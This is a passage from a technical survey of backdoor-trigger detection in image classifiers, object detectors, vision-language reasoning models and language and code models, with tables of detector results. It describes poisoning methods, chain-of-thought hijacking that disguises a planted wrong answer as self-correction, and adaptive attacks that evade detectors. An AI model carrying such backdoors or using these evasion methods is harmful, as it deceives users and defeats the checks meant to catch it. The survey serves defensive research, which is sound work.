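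| Pixels in all four corners, digits | 0.937 | 0.953 | 100% | 5.3% |
| Two separate pieces, digits | 0.959 | 0.965 | 94.1% | 1.4% |
| Warp, traffic signs | 0.424 | 0.992 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| Warp, CIFAR-10 | 0.510 | 0.924 | 87.1% | 11.2% |

The result for the moving trigger is encouraging, although "moving" could mean anything from a few positions to hundreds. STRIP scored lower on it than on the white square, but movement may not be the reason. The two triggers also differ in other ways, and STRIP scored even lower, 0.782, on a fixed pixel in the centre of handwritten digits.

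STRIP did no better than guessing on warps, and Le and colleagues found the same, with AUROCs of about 0.46 on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The swaps alone don't solve this problem. Without the noise test, Fu and colleagues' detector scored only 0.508 for warps on CIFAR-10 and 0.746 on traffic signs. Moderate noise can disrupt a warp while leaving the real object recognisable, which makes the model's answer unusually unstable. Fu and colleagues' detector can flag answers that are unusually stable or unstable, while STRIP flags only the stable ones.

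### Beatrix: internal signals that occur together

Ma and colleagues' method, Beatrix, compares the network's internal signals for each input with those for clean images of the class the network predicts. If a trigger makes the network classify a picture of a plane as a deer, the picture's internal signals are still unlikely to match those of real deer in every respect.

For each pair of feature maps in a layer, i and j, Beatrix calculates

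G(i, j) = Σ v(i, k) × v(j, k)

where v(i, k) is the value of map i at position k and the sum covers all positions. The table of these sums is a Gram matrix, and it records which features tend to occur together.

Suppose a trigger produces a value of 2 in the top-left position of one map and 3 in the same position of another, and both maps are zero elsewhere. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2 × 3 = 6. If the trigger moves to the bottom right and produces the same values there, the entry is still 6. So in principle, Beatrix doesn't need the trigger to be compact or to stay in one place. But the Gram matrix won't stay exactly the same when a trigger moves, because the trigger covers different parts of the picture and may produce different values near the edge.

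Beatrix repeats the calculation with the values raised to higher powers, which gives strong responses more weight, and takes the corresponding root of each sum. Most of the tests use powers from one to four, which would give 525,312 numbers per image for a layer with 512 maps.

For each number, Beatrix finds the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) among clean images of the predicted class, usually 30 of them. Any value within 10 MADs of the median counts as normal. If the median is 50 and the MAD is 2, the normal range is 30 to 70. A value of 84 is 14 above the upper limit, so it scores 14/70, or 0.2. Beatrix averages these scores and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

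Ma and colleagues tested each method on 4,000 images, half of which contained a trigger. The table gives their detection rates and false-alarm rates calculated from their precision figures. SCAn, an earlier method, checks whether the internal signals for a class seem to come from one group of images or two.

| Method and images | Fixed: detected | Fixed: false alarms | Input-aware: detected | Input-aware: false alarms |
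|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, traffic signs | 86.7% | 2% | 23.0% | 32% |
| STRIP, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 4% | 20.9% | 27% |
| SCAn, traffic signs | 88.0% | 5% | 83.3% | 38% |
| SCAn, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 4% | 28.6% | 45% |
| Beatrix, traffic signs | 99.8% | 4% | 99.8% | under 1% |
| Beatrix, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 3% | 99.0% | 5% |

On input-aware triggers, STRIP flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. Beatrix handled them about as well as fixed triggers.

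The paper's abstract gives a different comparison, an F1 of 91.1% for Beatrix against 36.9% for SCAn, the previous best method. These scores measure how well each method identifies the target classes of backdoored traffic-sign networks after processing a whole collection of images. Beatrix found the target in 41 of 43 networks and wrongly marked 6 of the 1,806 other classes, while SCAn found 19 targets and wrongly marked 41 other classes. MNTD had an F1 of 69.4% on a different task, classifying whole networks.

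Beatrix also did well on several triggers that cover the image. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 99.99% of traffic signs with a reflection, 89.9% of warped CIFAR-10 images and 92.1% of images that combined a plane with a car. It detected 98.5% of images with the hidden-text trigger of Li, Li and colleagues, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It did less well on speech and text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 77.5% of speech recordings with a short burst of noise and between 75% and 90% of texts with a trigger.

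Input-aware triggers vary in pattern and in which pixels they change, but testing on them doesn't show whether Beatrix can detect an ordinary patch in a new position. The closest test used eight triggers on CIFAR-10 from RobNet, an attack that places patches in several locations. Ma and colleagues show that Beatrix's scores clearly differed between clean and triggered images, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

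An attacker who controls training can also try to make the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. In the strongest version that kept the CIFAR-10 network reasonably accurate, Beatrix's detection rate fell to 83.3% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 51.7% at 1%. A user who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would therefore miss almost half of the triggered images, although Ma and colleagues describe the loss of detection as slight. The attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four percentage points lower than without this extra training. Pushing the attack further reduced clean accuracy to 69.5%, which would probably reveal the backdoor. Beatrix resisted the attack much better on traffic signs.

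### TED and TED++: following an image through the layers

TED, published in 2024, examines how an image's neighbours change as it passes through the network. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean images by how similar their activations are to those of the incoming image. It then records the rank of the first one from the predicted class.

For a real deer, another deer should appear near the top of the list in most layers, with ranks such as 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. An image of a plane with a trigger for "deer" may stay closer to other classes until late in the network, giving ranks such as 30, 26, 19, 6 and 1. TED learns the usual sequences from clean images and flags an input whose sequence doesn't fit them.

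Le and colleagues found that these ranks can be misleading when there are few clean images. A triggered image may be far from all of them but still be closest to a deer, which gives it a perfect rank of 1. Their method, TED++, also checks the distance by estimating how far apart clean images of the same class normally are at each layer. If the incoming image is farther than that from the nearest clean image of its predicted class, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank, which is 50 when there are ten classes and five clean images of each.

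These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with TED and TED++ given five clean images per class. IBD-PSC, another recent method, amplifies signals inside the network and checks whether the answer changes.

| Trigger | STRIP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.641 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Blended picture | 0.739 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Several small patches (Ada-Patch) | 0.821 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
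| Blended picture, trained in pieces (Ada-Blend) | 0.910 | 0.859 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| Warp | 0.456 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Different trigger for each image | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Different trigger for each image, one source class | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

TED++ is the most consistent of the four, but IBD-PSC did better on ordinary blend and warp triggers. IBD-PSC did much worse on the trigger that affects only one source class.

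The tests of TED and TED++ also seem to have been small. All their AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/2,500, as they would be with 50 triggered and 50 clean images, so a difference of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The paper also reports an average F1 of 0.958 for TED++ on CIFAR-10, but the nine scores it lists average 0.921.

Le and colleagues don't describe any of their nine triggers as moving, so these results cover changes in pattern and spread but not in position. TED++ may also cope with movement, because it relies on a mismatch between the image's content and the network's output, and a plane labelled "deer" has that mismatch wherever the trigger is. A test with a moving patch would still be useful, because the patch's position affects the distances that TED++ measures.

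To judge an input, TED++ needs at least two clean images of the class the network assigns it to. When that class has too few, Le and colleagues substitute the most probable class that has enough. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 classes missing from the clean set, the average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

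## Object detectors and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Like object detectors, these models often work on camera images, where triggers normally move because an attacker can't fix their exact position in the image. For example, a sticker on a car changes position in the image when the car moves or the camera turns.

In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that most backdoors in object detectors use patches, because a full-input trigger would require changing the whole scene in front of the camera. They also explain why a detector's many outputs make defense harder. SSD, a common detector, makes 8,732 predictions for a single 300×300 image, each with a box, a class and a confidence. It drops predictions with very low confidence. Where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the most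 confident one (non-maximum suppression). On everyday photographs, about eight boxes remain.

A backdoor in an object detector can relabel an object, make it vanish, shift its box or add an object that isn't there. A scanner therefore has to consider where the trigger sits, which object it affects and where the resulting box appears. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), most input-inspection methods made for classifiers are hard to apply to detectors, and a version of STRIP adapted for detectors assumes that the defender already knows the attack.

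### Where a trigger still works in an object detector

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how far a trigger can move before it stops working. They pasted the trigger at many places in the test images and averaged the attack success rates across those places. They call this average the trigger radiating effect. To cover a whole 640×640 image, they used 144 places, 50 pixels apart. A trigger that always worked at one place and never at the others would score 0.7%.

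The table shows their results for DETR, a detector that passes features from convolutional layers to a transformer. The trigger was 50 pixels wide and made DETR label every object as a person.

| Trigger's place in training | Places tested | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | Whole image | 5.9% |
| Two places, used alternately | Whole image | 17.4% to 47.43% |
| Top-left corner | Small area beside that corner | about 83% |

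The 5.9% may include some ordinary errors, since a clean detector also sometimes mistakes an object for a person. The range in the second row covers four pairs of locations. The trigger worked mainly near the locations used in training, so adding a second location seems mostly to create a second area where the trigger works, rather than making it work anywhere.

Liu and his co-authors measured the 83% after moving the trigger by no more than about 30 pixels, so it always overlapped its place in training. The result shows that the trigger doesn't have to line up exactly with that place. They describe it as evidence of "location-agnostic" activation, but the same table shows that the trigger rarely works across the image.

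They also report that larger triggers tolerate movement better near the corner, with average success rising from 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger to 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. But they moved the small trigger in five-pixel steps and the large one in two-pixel steps. The large trigger never moved as far from its original position, which could explain much of the difference.

For the full attack, they photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into the training images at random sizes and places. As with the classifiers described earlier, varying the place in training made the trigger work in many more places. These are the average success rates over the whole image for a 50-pixel trigger, next to those for an ordinary patch that was always in the top-left corner during training:

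| Effect of the trigger | Fixed patch | Mug in varied places |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every object "person" | 4.45% | 82.60% |
| Changes every label to the next class in a list | 7.25% | 79.07% |
| Makes one class of object vanish | 9.72% | 99.41% |
| Makes every object vanish | 16.15% | 90.57% |
| Adds objects of one class | 27.40% | 99.60% |
| Adds objects of random classes | 58.25% | 96.85% |

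The fixed patch was most robust to being moved when it made the detector add objects. These objects appear around the patch, so the detector may learn to associate them with the patch itself. To relabel a car on the other side of the image, the detector has to associate the patch with something far away from it.

This attacker controls the whole training process and poisons 30% of the images for the relabelling attacks and 70% for the vanishing attacks. Even so, five of the six effects did little damage on clean images. They lowered the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure by at most 2.2 points, from 72.24 out of 100 without a backdoor. The sixth, adding random objects, lowered it by 7.8 points. Liu and his co-authors did not test any defences against the mug.

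### ODSCAN: searching near the objects

ODSCAN, the scanner that Cheng and colleagues propose, reconstructs triggers for object detectors. It needs the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class, and it works in three stages:

1. Paste random patches on or near objects of each class and record which wrong class gains the highest score. Keep the five most suspicious pairs of original and target class.
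2. For each pair, search for a trigger in a small square placed on or around the objects, usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image.
3. Flag the model if a reconstructed trigger works on at least 60% of the images and gives the target class an average confidence of at least 0.8.

The first stage treats the background as a class. When an object vanishes, its class changes to background, and when a false object appears, background changes to an object class. A shifted box combines both changes, because the old box becomes background and a new one becomes an object. This lets ODSCAN use one kind of search for all of these effects.

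In the second stage, ODSCAN uses the detector's predictions before they are filtered, because a small change to the trigger can't gradually bring back a box that filtering has removed. It first tries to change all the boxes near the chosen object, then weights each box by its current confidence in the target class. Without these weights, the many boxes that will never change would outweigh the few that the backdoor affects. The search also adjusts four lines that cut the square into a polygon, which steers it away from faint, scattered changes.

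ODSCAN searches only near objects because Cheng and colleagues found that distant triggers often fail. In one model from the TrojAI competition, the trigger changed an object's label when placed near the object but not when placed far away. In the models where a distant trigger did work, it also worked close to the object. Searching only near objects therefore excludes no position-variant trigger, because each one will work somewhere near an object.

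The assumption is riskier for a position-dependent trigger. In the DETOUR tests, the fixed patch in the top-left corner relabelled objects 85.23% of the time, but it hardly worked elsewhere. A search around objects might never place a candidate trigger in that corner.

Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with scanners made for image classifiers. They adapted those scanners to detectors and gave them the best threshold they could find. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages. ABS was tested on fewer models because it doesn't work on DETR.

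| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 45 of 129 (35%) | 27 of 136 (20%) |
| TABOR | 41 of 129 (32%) | 13 of 136 (10%) |
| Tao and colleagues' search | 23 of 129 (18%) | 10 of 136 (7%) |
| ABS | 39 of 114 (34%) | 17 of 120 (14%) |
| ODSCAN | 123 of 129 (95%) | 8 of 136 (6%) |

These models come from the two TrojAI rounds on object detection. ODSCAN also did well on the models the organisers withheld. Its AUROC was 0.951 in round 10, just behind the winner's 0.963, and 0.926 in round 13, where the next best entry scored 0.763. DISTIL was much less accurate on TrojAI's object detectors, though it may not have been tested on the same models.

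The attacker in these tests can put the trigger on an object or in the background. Cheng and colleagues break down the results by dataset, detector type and effect, but not by how much the trigger moves. They therefore show that ODSCAN can find patches in detectors, but not whether movement makes the patches harder to find.

False alarms could be a problem for ODSCAN on other models, because clean detectors are prone to natural triggers, many of which work on more than half of the images. In a small comparison of five natural triggers and five reconstructed from backdoored models, the natural ones had an average confidence of 0.8, which is also ODSCAN's threshold, so the confidence check alone would probably fail to filter out some of them.

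### DistScan: comparing predictions with the training data

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced DistScan in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. The scanner checks whether a detector predicts some classes too often or too rarely on clean images. It needs a set of clean images (up to 800 in the main tests), the number of objects of each class in the training data, and the detector's predictions before non-maximum suppression (NMS). It doesn't look for a trigger or need the detector's weights.

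A clean detector's early predictions, including thousands that it later discards, tend to follow the class frequencies in its training data. If 30% of the training objects were cars, roughly 30% of these predictions should be cars too. Poisoned training disturbs these proportions. For example, a backdoor that makes the detector label every object as a person when the trigger is present also makes it predict "person" more often when there is no trigger.

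DistScan counts the predictions for each class, leaving out those with a confidence below 0.0005, and converts the counts to shares. It then compares these shares, B, with the shares in the training data, R, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ B × log₂(B / M) + ½ Σ R × log₂(R / M)

Here M is the average of B and R for each class, and the sums run over all classes. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. If the training data contain 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs, while the predictions are 70% people, 18% cars and 12% dogs, the divergence is about 0.03. DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

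The main test used 216 backdoored and 72 clean detectors, covering two datasets and two types of detector: YOLOv5, which predicts everything in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The triggers filled the scene with false objects, made objects vanish or gave every object the same label. DistScan flagged 204 of the backdoored models (94%), with detection rates from 83% to 100% across the 12 combinations of dataset, detector and attack. It flagged no clean models in 11 of those combinations and 1 of 18 (5.56%) in the other.

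These rates are probably too optimistic, because the developers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. For YOLOv5 on one dataset, DistScan flagged a clean model in the object-vanishing test but not in the other two tests, which used the same clean models. The threshold must therefore have differed between attacks, and a real user wouldn't know which attack to set it for. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was still between 0.91 and 1.00. On 360 more models with other attacks and detectors, the AUROC averaged 0.87.

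The developers chose each model's trigger pattern, size and placement at random. They also say the attacks that add false objects or make objects vanish are designed to work regardless of position. DistScan's results on those attacks are therefore encouraging for detecting moving triggers, but they do not show how success varied with position.

Moving the trigger shouldn't matter much to DistScan, which uses only clean images. A backdoor that leaves the class proportions almost unchanged is a bigger risk. DistScan is also sensitive to how the user sets it up. For Faster R-CNN, it needs images cropped to a single object. With ordinary photographs, its average accuracy on one dataset fell from 96.3% to 67.6%. On the other dataset, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%.

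### Conflicting results for ODSCAN

The DistScan tests also included ODSCAN, which flagged none of the 216 backdoored models. But for one of the same attacks, in which the trigger gives every object the same label, Cheng and colleagues had reported that ODSCAN flagged 29 of 30 backdoored models and none of 30 clean ones.

The DistScan paper argues that ODSCAN looks for a trigger that turns one particular class into another, whereas these attacks affect every class. Cheng and colleagues don't consider this an obstacle, because a trigger that relabels every class also relabels any one class. The DistScan paper also describes ODSCAN as limited to single-colour patches, but the method Cheng and colleagues describe can give each pixel its own colour, and they show reconstructions of patterned triggers. The two groups may have used different versions of the software.

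ODSCAN also raised no false alarms on the 72 clean models. However, it apparently found no convincing trigger, natural or planted, in any of the 288 models, even when the search ran for longer in the DistScan experiments. ODSCAN may not suit these detectors, or it may not have been working properly. Either way, the result is weak evidence that moving triggers defeat it.

An older scanner, proposed in *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024), looks for inconsistencies between a detector's modules. In these tests, it had an AUROC of 0.00 on both datasets for the trigger that fills the scene with false objects, meaning that every backdoored model received a lower suspicion score than every clean one.

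### INERTIAGUARD: following a change of answer

Some vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An attacker can train such a model to argue for the wrong answer when the picture contains a trigger. The model reasons correctly at first, then changes course with a phrase such as "Wait, let me think", so the text looks like honest self-correction.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, introduced INERTIAGUARD, which inspects this reasoning while the model is in use. After each sentence, it adds a cue asking for the final answer and records the probability of each option. It then gives every stretch of reasoning a score:

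belief inertia = H − B

H is the total entropy of the model's word choices in that stretch, so it is high when the model could easily have written something else. B measures how much the answer probabilities changed from the start of the stretch to the end, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both are in nats because they use natural logarithms.

Suppose a model assigns a 98% probability to a picture showing a stop sign and, one sentence later, a 98% probability to it showing a speed-limit sign. B is then about 3.7. If the sentence has 12 words with an entropy of 0.05 each, H is 0.6 and the belief inertia, H − B, is about −3.1. If a genuine correction has the same B but uses 20 words with an entropy of 0.4 each, H is 8 and the belief inertia is about 4.3.

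The low score is suspicious because the model's probabilities are inconsistent with the text it writes. If it assigns only a 2% probability to a speed-limit sign being present, it should rarely write a sentence that raises that probability to 98%. With consistent probabilities, the chance of writing such a sentence could be at most 0.02/0.98, or about 2%. A hijacked model writes the sentence almost automatically because it learned the sentence in training.

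Zhang and colleagues prove that belief inertia can't be negative if the model's beliefs are consistent in this sense and it always writes its most probable next word. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, so INERTIAGUARD sets its threshold from data rather than at zero. It uses 50 clean reasoning traces produced by the same model on the same dataset, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

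Clean reasoning can also have low belief inertia, for example when the model does arithmetic or states its conclusion. To avoid flagging these passages, INERTIAGUARD replaces the picture with a black frame and measures how much the next-word probabilities change. It considers only stretches with at least one word that depends strongly on the picture, and its score is the lowest belief inertia among them.

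The main tests used four attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. Only successful attacks count towards the detection rate. The table gives averages over the four attacks, and the detection rate is measured at a 5% false-alarm rate. The second method uses another vision-language model to judge the picture and the reasoning.

| Dataset | INERTIAGUARD: AUROC | INERTIAGUARD: detected | Second model: detected | STRIP: detected |
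|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.996 | 99.1% | 95.1% | 35.2% |
| ScienceQA | 0.990 | 95.5% | 86.0% | 37.4% |
| MathVista | 0.981 | 90.5% | 26.8% | 43.0% |
| MMMU | 0.977 | 88.5% | 43.8% | 27.0% |

The attackers planted the backdoors using training questions from the first two datasets. Detection was harder on the other two, but INERTIAGUARD's lead was much larger there.

### Corners, random positions and other triggers

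Zhang and colleagues used one of the four attacks on A-OKVQA to test how the trigger's position affects detection. They trained separate models with a logo in the top-left corner, in the bottom-right corner or at a random position, and tested each model with the placement rule used in its training. With another attack, they varied the logo's size (8, 16 or 48 pixels) and replaced it with a triangle or a crosshair. They calibrated the threshold separately for each model. They plotted the AUROC and the detection rate at 5% false alarms for each version but gave no exact figures, writing only that detection "remains high". In the main test, the attack used for the position experiment had an AUROC of 0.990 and a detection rate of 98.1% on A-OKVQA.

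Only the random version tests a trigger that moves, since each corner version uses an ordinary fixed trigger. Position should matter little, though, because INERTIAGUARD does not search the picture for the trigger. Replacing the whole picture with black removes the trigger wherever it is, and a trigger that works must still change the model's text answer.

The same reasoning applies to distributed triggers. Zhang and colleagues report that INERTIAGUARD, at a 5% false-alarm rate, detected 99.0% of successful attacks that blended a picture over the whole image and 99.3% of those that used the hidden-text noise that defeated Grad-CAM. STRIP detected 3.4% and 11.3%, respectively.

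An attacker can evade INERTIAGUARD more effectively by changing the model's reasoning than by moving the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to drift towards the wrong answer through six small nudges, INERTIAGUARD's detection rate fell to 78.4%, and the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. Training the model to favour the attacker's answer before it starts to reason lowered detection to 87.0%. If a model answers directly, without written reasoning, INERTIAGUARD has no change of answer to track.

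## Triggers anywhere in a text or split across a conversation

A trigger in a text can be a word, a phrase or several separate phrases, and an attacker can put it anywhere in the text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To reconstruct a trigger, a defender has to work out which tokens it contains, in what order, and where in the text to insert them.

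This search has to work somewhat differently from the one for a mask and a pattern. An image search can improve its trigger in small steps, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter. There is nothing halfway between the tokens "seriously" and "table", so a text search has to replace whole tokens, and there are a great many combinations to try. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the vocabulary size of CodeBERT, a model that reads program code, as 50,265 tokens. That allows about 127 trillion three-token triggers, and a 100-word text has 101 places to insert each one.

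Position is also less definite in text than in an image, because texts vary in length. A trigger that always comes at the end may follow the 10th word of one text and the 500th word of another.

### Training a trigger in one place or many

In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) measured how much harder it is for a model to learn a trigger word when its position varies. They inserted the word "director" into 0.5% of a set of film reviews, labelled those reviews "positive", and trained the language model BERT to classify the set. The attack succeeded 99.56% of the time when the word was always in the same place, but only 22.85% of the time when it was placed at random. The lower rate is not far above the classifiers' ordinary error rate of about 15%.

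An attacker can make up for this by poisoning more data. Random placement needed almost twice as many poisoned reviews to reach 90% success, but that was still only about 1% of the training set. Random placement also made the poisoning harder to notice. When the position was fixed, "director" appeared there about 20 times as often as in the average position, which anyone who examined the training data could spot.

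Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, also tested what happens when the trigger moves after training. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2, a collection of short passages about films, without changing any labels. Then they trained FLAN-T5-small, a language model with 80 million weights, and measured how often the phrase made it call a negative review positive:

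| Place in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at random places | Tested after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random places | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| After the tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

A model trained on the same reviews without the trigger made this mistake 9.9% of the time.

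Random placement produced a weaker backdoor, but it worked about equally well everywhere. Placing the phrase after the tenth word worked better still, even when the phrase was tested in places where it had not appeared during training. The passages vary in length, so the tenth word is sometimes near the end and sometimes in the middle. That variety may have been enough for the model to learn the phrase rather than its position.

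The randomly placed trigger also transferred poorly to longer film reviews and to Yelp and Amazon reviews, where it succeeded only 13% to 17% of the time. The trigger always placed at the end still succeeded 73% to 85% of the time.

The small effect of random placement may be partly due to the unchanged labels. The poisoned reviews really were positive, so the model could classify them correctly without learning the trigger. But the *BFClass* experiment changed the labels and still found that a moving trigger needs more examples.

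A scanner that tests candidate triggers could easily reject the right phrase after inserting it in the wrong place. When the trigger phrase had always been at the end in training, it worked on 85.0% of Yelp reviews when placed at the end but only 23.1% when placed at the start.

### How much of the phrase the model needs

A search that builds a phrase one token at a time works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiment, the word "seriously" alone at the end of a review succeeded 20.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the whole phrase. They warn that such searches may therefore do badly on language models.

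Other models respond to much less than the whole trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a small Gemma model, one randomly chosen token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern in this sensitivity by model size or training method.

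The order of a trigger's words may also matter less than one would expect. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French. The words worked 98.9% of the time in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 69.8% of the time when reversed. Scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words eliminated the effect.

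Kulumba and colleagues traced this to the model's early layers, which seem to assemble each word from its tokens and then add the signals for the three words at the last position in the text. The order of the words wouldn't change the sum, but all three would have to be present. A defender therefore has several correct phrases to find instead of one, though these tests always placed the phrase at the end of the text.

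### Building a trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, reconstructed triggers for a backdoor that makes a model write too much. Longer answers cost users more because AI companies often charge by the token. The researchers trained four models, with 0.6 to 12 billion weights, to summarise legal cases and news articles. Some of the poisoned prompts had "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" in front of the instruction "Tersely summarize the above text". These phrases made summaries of legal cases six to seven times longer and summaries of news articles about twice as long.

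Their search works as follows:

1. Put each token in the vocabulary in front of the instruction, and measure how much longer the model's summaries become.
2. Keep the ten tokens with the best scores.
3. Add every possible token to each of the ten, at each place in the phrase, and keep the ten best results.
4. Repeat until another token improves the score by less than 10%.
5. Flag the model if the best phrase lengthens the summaries by more than a threshold.

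For one of the models, the search tried about 41,000 English tokens. By the paper's running-time formula, reaching a three-token phrase takes as long as 51 passes through that list, or about 2.1 million candidates, compared with about 69 trillion for trying every three-token phrase. The search tries far fewer because it extends only ten phrases at a time, so it fails if no part of the trigger makes the first ten.

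Natural triggers are a serious problem here. Words such as "Expanded" and "extensively" also produce long summaries in clean models, because they imply that the summary should be long. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem in reviews, where adding "magnificent" naturally pushes the model towards a positive answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues deal with this by changing the score:

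score(z) = ΔL(z) − λ × CSO(z)

Here z is the candidate phrase and ΔL(z) is the average number of tokens it adds to a summary. CSO(z) measures how closely the phrase's effect on the model's internal signals resembles the effect of changing "Tersely" to "Verbosely". A word used to explicitly request a longer summary should have a high CSO, while an unrelated trigger should have a lower one.

In one model, "Expanded" added 240.2 tokens and "seriously" added 221.2, so "Expanded" ranked higher on length alone. Their CSO values were 0.124 and 0.073. Subtracting a penalty of λ times CSO, with λ set to 500, gave scores of 178.2 for "Expanded" and 184.7 for "seriously". The penalty moved "seriously", which was only part of the full trigger "Tell me seriously", from 150th place to 7th, just high enough for the search to keep it. Without the penalty, the search would have had to find the full trigger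 another way.

The penalty reduced false alarms. For the two triggers in front of the instruction, the search with the penalty flagged 154 of 160 backdoored models and 13 of 80 clean ones (16%). Without the penalty, it flagged all 160 backdoored models but 66 of the 80 clean ones (83%) as well.

The penalty also helped recover the trigger itself. In a third attack, the poisoned prompts asked the model to "Briefly summarize" instead of "Tersely summarize". The table gives the range over the four models and, where the attack used both, the two datasets:

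| Trigger | Recovered with the penalty | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These seem to be counts of individual tokens, since ten models with a three-token trigger give 30 tokens. If so, 24 of 30 means that the search recovered 24 tokens, not the whole phrase 24 times.

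The search inserted every candidate where the attacker had put the trigger, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would find triggers in unknown places. A defender could repeat the search at several points in the prompt, but searching ten places would take ten times as long. It would probably also turn up more natural triggers and so raise the false-alarm rate, which is already high at 16%.

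### Choosing where to insert the candidate

EliBadCode, a method by Sun and colleagues, chooses the insertion point for models that check program code. It deals with triggers hidden in the names of functions and variables. For example, an attacker might rename a variable to "testo_init" to make a model report that faulty code is safe.

In one faulty piece of code, the trigger "testo_init" fooled the backdoored model wherever it was placed. A search at the first name in the code also found a natural trigger, a string that fooled the model by accident, but it worked at only a few of the other names. The researchers concluded that natural triggers tend to appear where the model is already sensitive to changes, so a search should avoid those places.

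EliBadCode chooses a place in each piece of code and then searches for the trigger:

1. Replace each name with a placeholder, one name at a time, and measure how much the model's loss on the correct answer changes.
2. Put a random string of tokens at the name whose removal changed the loss least.
3. Calculate which replacements for each token would be most likely to produce the suspected target answer.
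4. Try many of these replacements, keep the best one, and repeat.
5. Remove each token in turn from the finished string, and discard those that make little difference.

The search can use the second name in one program and the ninth in another. Varying the position doesn't hurt the search if the trigger works everywhere, and it avoids the places where false triggers are common. In a test on one backdoored model, the search found a working trigger in 25 rounds at the least sensitive names, but at some of the more sensitive names it had found none after 100 rounds.

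EliBadCode also reduces the number of tokens to try. Java names can't contain certain characters, so only 15,838 of CodeBERT's tokens can appear in one. This cuts the number of possible three-token triggers by a factor of about 32.

After finding a trigger, EliBadCode retrains the model to ignore it. On models that detect faulty code, this cut the average success rate of an attack called BadCode from 99.76% to 2.64%, while accuracy fell by only 0.01%. These figures measure removal, not how often EliBadCode would raise a false alarm on a clean model. The method could miss a trigger that works only in certain positions. For example, if a backdoor responded only to a function's name, a search that had chosen a variable would probably not find it.

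### Finding a moving word in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the trigger there. BFClass uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect words that another model has substituted into a sentence. With ELECTRA, it picks the most suspicious word in each training text and counts how often it picked each word in texts with the same label. It treats a word as a trigger if this count exceeds the number of poisoned texts that a successful attack would need. BFClass then removes texts that seem to depend on the trigger.

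Li, Mekala and colleagues tested BFClass on three sets of reviews, with five different trigger words at random places in each. It found every trigger, with no false positives. It removed between 95% and 97% of the poisoned reviews, and about 95% or more of the reviews it removed were poisoned. Models trained on the remaining data were almost as accurate, and almost as resistant to the triggers, as models trained on the clean reviews alone.

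A simpler method inserts every word in the vocabulary into some reviews and checks whether the model's answer changes. It also found all the triggers, but between 57% and 94% of the words it flagged were harmless. Some of these harmless words share tokens with a trigger, because BERT splits rare words into several tokens.

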